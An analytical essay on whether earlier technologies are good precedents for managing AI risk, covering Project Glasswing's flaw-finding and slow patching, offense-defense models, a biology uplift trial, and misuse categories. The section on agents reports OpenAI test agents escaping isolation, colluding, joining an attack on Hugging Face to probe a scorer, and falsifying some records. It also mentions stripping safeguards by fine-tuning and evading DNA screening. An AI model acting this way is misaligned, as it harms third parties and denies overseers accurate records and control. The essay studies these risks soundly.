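Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest deliberate attempt so far to use an adaptation buffer. From 7 April 2026 the company gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026).

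Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Anthropic model in an earlier version. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the apparently serious flaws and found that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

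Repairs to open-source software have been much slower. The May figures in this table come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

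The share of reported flaws known to be patched doubled, but the number not known to be patched tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Some of those reports were probably wrong, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without announcing it. But several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list, against 37,966 findings. That comparison makes the repair rate look worse than it is. The findings include candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as suspected flaws that nobody has yet checked. The public list is also incomplete, since VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic,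 and it leaves out the partners' own software. Still, only 15 more flaws were marked as fixed between 8 September and 2 November, while Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings.

Checking suspected flaws has become as much of a bottleneck as patching them. In October Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. It then offered maintainers a tool for scanning their own projects and checking the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who had ended curl's bug bounty because of worthless AI reports, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had assessed 25 and rejected 19 of those.

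Companies that own their code can fix it faster. Microsoft shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in the first eleven months of 2026, or more than 460 a month, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Hackaday attributes the increase to AI tools in general, so not all of it can be attributed to Glasswing.

VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic, or 0.45%, and took this as a sign that the danger had been exaggerated. But most flaws are never known to be exploited. Hackaday reports that about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, or about 0.2%, were on the American government's list of exploited flaws, though VulnCheck and the government use different sources. Early repair may also have prevented some attacks.

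But delay is getting more dangerous. The developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote logins, have several times seen someone else independently find a flaw that AI tools had already identified. In November, Google reported that at least one group no longer needed a human to turn a new patch into a working attack, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

The first partners included few organisations in power, water or health care. In June Anthropic added about 150 more partners, in over 15 countries, to fill some of these gaps. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools. Many can benefit without joining by installing patches from software suppliers that are partners.

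Outsiders have had trouble judging the results. Partners at first had to keep their findings confidential, though Anthropic later relaxed this rule, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. About two months after the launch, the public list gave details of only 27 of its 1,611 entries, by the Atlantic Council's count. Companies have good reasons to keep unpatched flaws secret, but secrecy also protects their claims from scrutiny. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected to being asked to trust Anthropic and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's evidence that Mythos was ahead of its time doesn't settle that dispute, because it mostly concerns how well models build attacks.

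## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Encryption and malware are good precedents for an AI model that anyone can copy, but poor ones for a model that takes actions nobody asked for. How useful an older technology is as a precedent therefore depends on which property of AI causes the danger.

### Months instead of decades

It took more than thirty years after Nils Bohlin invented his seat belt for most Americans in front seats to wear it. Microsoft hardened Windows much faster, but 31 months still passed between Bill Gates's memo and the update that turned the firewall on. Open models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months. An effort like Microsoft's would take roughly four to eight times as long as that gap.

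Attackers also have less to do before they can use a new technology. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology. A criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital has to find the money, choose a supplier and check that the change won't stop its scanners from working.

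However, adaptation can still help if it is incomplete when the buffer ends. Americans who first wore seat belts in 1985 were safer from then on, even though they could have done so years earlier. Preparation can also start before the capability arrives. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. Some defences are quick to deploy. Microsoft, for example, can now send a software fix to millions of computers at once.

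The older cases are therefore a fair guide to measures that a few companies can carry out for everybody, but they give too much reason for optimism about measures that every school and water company has to carry out for itself. Adapting late is also acceptable only if people can bear the harm in the meantime.

### The size of the worst event

Americans learned how to make cars safer from an enormous number of crashes. Federal researchers could measure the effect of a new steering column only because so many drivers had crashed with and without one. Even after the Oklahoma City bombing, the country could investigate and reconsider its rules. If a virus killed millions, people would learn which defences were missing only after a terrible loss.

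The danger also grows with the number of attempts. If each serious attack has a 1% chance of getting past every defence, the chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds is about 63%.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) complains that much thinking about AI concentrates on extremes such as human extinction and radical abundance. He thinks many futures in between are possible, with frequent incidents costing millions to billions of dollars. He borrows the term "normal accidents" from Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another too quickly for anyone to intervene. If Jackson is right, people will have many survivable AI failures to learn from.

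Societies will still need to learn lessons that are relevant to the threat. Banks would learn a great deal from a thousand AI-assisted frauds, but those frauds wouldn't help anyone make a vaccine. Natural epidemics are better practice for a biological attack because they test disease monitoring, hospitals and stocks of masks. In this respect, the comparison holds for fraud and most hacking but fails for attacks that could kill millions.

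### Several dangers from one model

A nuclear power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors know what to look for. Klyman and Piliero observe in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that AI has no such dividing line. A system that helps a chemist find a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

The internet is the nearest precedent for a technology with so many harmful uses. Worms, spam and ransomware became serious problems over about 25 years, but a single AI model could make hacking, fraud and biological attacks easier in the same month. Power companies, banks and DNA suppliers would then all need money and experts at once. Toner thinks this is one way her own strategy could fail.

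But many defences work regardless of how the attacker prepared. A DNA company that recognises a dangerous sequence can refuse to make it, whether a person or a program designed it. Kapoor and Narayanan make the same point about tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps in biological defences. So society doesn't need a new defence for every new model, and past experience with each threat remains useful. But none of the earlier technologies forced a country to strengthen so many defences at once, so nobody knows how quickly a country could do it.

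### Files that nobody can recall

The comparison with older software is most useful for showing how hard copying is to control. American export rules did not keep PGP in the United States, and nobody could recall the Morris worm. After the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that, in its first draft, would have banned distributing bomb-making information on the internet. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Once the information was widely available, punishing harmful use made more sense than banning distribution.

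People can improve a published AI model, unlike a bomb recipe or a 1991 copy of the encryption program PGP, which still does only what it did then. They can retrain the model, connect it to new tools or, as Klyman and Piliero note, cheaply strip out its safeguards by training it on dangerous data.

AI also needs advanced chips, its closest equivalent to enriched uranium. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's supply of the computing power needed to build AI models. Governments might use that concentration to limit who trains the largest models, but it gives them little control over who runs a finished one. The precedents of encryption and malware apply to models that are already public. They don't settle whether a company should publish its next model, which it can still keep private.

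### When defenders have the same tools

Defenders can use AI too, but whether this helps them more than attackers may depend on how much each side invests. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied this with a simple model of software flaws. A program contains N unknown flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them on average. The attacker and the defender search independently, and nobody adds new flaws. If the attacker spends A units of effort and the defender spends D, the attacker can expect to hold this many flaws that the defender has missed:

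A × (N − D) / N

The formula caps A and D at N, because nobody can find more flaws than exist. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example has ten flaws and equal spending. The other columns in this table apply the same formula to defenders who spend less.

| Attacker's effort | Defender spends the same | Defender spends half as much | Defender spends nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 5 |
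| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When attacker and defender put in equal effort, increasing that effort at first helps the attacker, who finds flaws the defender has missed. Beyond five units of effort, the defender has found so many flaws that the attacker's advantage shrinks. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall. A wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful as one along half of it, because attackers can concentrate on the gap.

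In the model, better AI tools have the same effect as more effort by both sides, so they could favour attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect was uncertain, because both sides might find the same flaws with automated tools, which would help the defender.

The model is too favourable to defenders in one respect, because it treats a flaw as harmless once they have found it. The slow repairs under Project Glasswing show that finding a flaw is often easier than fixing it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the result matters only if companies invest in defence. Many small organisations are closer to the table's right-hand column.

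*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) uses a different model, in which attackers' AI also reduces the value of defenders' AI. The more a defender invests, the more an attacker can gain from each extra unit of spending, so a defender's early advantage can shrink. This result describes only the effect of extra spending and doesn't mean that a company would be safer with no defences.

Defenders may never catch up with some kinds of attack. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting it. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through, so one gets through if the attacker fires four, and 100 get through if it fires 400. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever launch enough interceptors to change this pattern. They think defence against drone swarms might eventually do better, because defending drones can hover, coordinate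 and attack several targets in turn.

Biology could be more like the missiles. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a poison that a somewhat weaker model designed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Shared tools are therefore a good reason for hope about software whose owners can find and fix its flaws quickly, but a much weaker one about disease.

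### Agents that act on their own

Dynamite and guns do nothing until somebody uses them. Computer worms spread without anyone directing each step, but they followed fixed instructions. When network operators blocked Slammer's traffic, the worm could not look for another way in. AI agents can change their methods when something blocks them.

OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, during a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. METR, which evaluates AI systems, describes what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its investigators had access to more than a thousand records of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had accidentally been given impossible tasks, and they began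 looking for ways to cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. METR later concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Others reasoned that the attack was outside their assignment but joined anyway. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

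The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the records. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the published report, but METR said that, except where noted, the company had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

Much of the remedy is familiar from earlier computer security. Companies can separate programs from one another, give them as little access as possible and keep records that the programs can't alter. The incident was also survivable. METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. Societies have learned from other accidents in much the same way. But one of the investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning and might be the last one people get.

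Defences against computer worms help to contain AI agents, but they are not enough. AI agents could recruit hundreds of copies to work around a restriction, or tamper with the evidence that investigators would need afterwards, and no earlier technology in wide use could do either.

### Hands-on barriers in biology

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill, much as a bomb-maker needs ingredients. AI can supply instructions more easily than practical skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much the instructions help.

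Researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safety filters turned off. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their tasks resembled the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

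| Result | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the results were consistent with AI having more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by more than half. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. But the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

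The trial is good evidence that practical skill was still a serious barrier in 2025, but the models it used were more than a year old by late 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports a newer study in which novices using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those using only the internet, though the tasks were done at a computer. It also reports that AI agents beat the typical human expert at designing DNA fragments and evading the screening of DNA orders. Such screening is one of the physical chokepoints that defenders hope to rely on.

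For now, controls on bomb ingredients are a useful precedent for biology, provided that researchers repeat such trials with current models. They help little against hacking, because an attacker may need no materials other than a computer.

### The technologies that are missing

Societies survived dynamite, cars, guns, encryption, malware, spam and drones. If one dangerous technology in ten destroyed the civilisation that invented it, historians in a surviving civilisation would still find that people had coped every time. The historians could not tell from that record alone whether the true share was one in ten or zero.

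In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that new norms and institutions have always made disruptive changes governable, though he accepts that AI could break the pattern. His examples include nuclear weapons, which governments managed partly by restricting them, and the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's people. The Black Death shows that a society can recover even after suffering that no one would willingly accept.

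Studying only technologies that escaped control also makes control look hopeless. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. People forget the weapons that nobody built, so they probably underestimate how often restraint has worked. But some of these projects needed years of expensive work before they could produce anything useful, while AI companies can sell each new model.

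*Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses past restrictions to argue for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It says such a ban could leave today's chatbots alone. Its examples include controls on nuclear fission, drugs, housing and hairdressing. Hairdressing licences are weak evidence, because governments don't fear that a rival will gain an advantage by leaving hairdressers unlicensed. Nuclear controls are a better precedent, though Kapoor and Narayanan point out that these controls took treaties, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

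Precedents can be useful even when the technologies differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some of the best lessons came from failures. For example, Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, so secrecy may not give an AI company the long lead it expects. Hatz also reports the method's weaknesses: nobody can rerun history with a different policy, many lessons rest on a single case, and the surviving records may be biased.

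Klyman and Piliero recommend using several analogies and looking at limits on behaviour as well as on technology. A US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea restrained dangerous manoeuvres without limiting which ships either country could own. Anyone choosing precedents for AI should therefore start with a particular property and look for both successes and failures, including restrictions that worked and adaptations that failed.

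### Ordinary misuse, catastrophic misuse and loss of control

Ordinary misuse means crimes such as fraud, spam and ransomware, which AI makes cheaper or more effective. The older cases are strong evidence here because each attack is usually survivable, and defenders can learn from it and use many of the same tools as attackers. The main differences with AI are the speed of change and the number of organisations that have to respond.

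Catastrophic misuse means an attack that could kill thousands or millions of people, or cripple something millions depend on. Spam filters and seat belts are poor guides to preventing it, because people judged them by averages and accepted some failures. Controls on bomb ingredients, DNA screening, and nuclear and biological weapons are closer precedents. But a treaty can ban a weapon without giving anyone the means to check compliance. Klyman and Piliero note that no global agency inspects countries or enforces the rules under the Biological Weapons Convention.

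Loss of control means that people can no longer stop or correct an AI system that is acting against their interests. Toner says her case for adaptation does not cover this danger. She writes that societies have long experience of bad people acquiring powerful tools, but none of machines more capable than people. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that there may be no warning before a disaster, and that governments might not respond well to a warning if one came.

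The failure of past restrictions is also weakest as evidence about restricting the most advanced AI models, because only a few companies can train them. Police could not watch every gun owner or everyone who downloaded the encryption program PGP.

Nuclear power may be a closer precedent for AI than any of the widely available technologies, because a small number of known operators run dangerous equipment under inspection. Some of the work Hatz reviewed proposes requiring AI companies to show in advance that certain risks are below a fixed limit, as nuclear operators must. But engineers testing an AI system, unlike those testing a reactor's valves and pumps, have to consider that the system might falsify the results.
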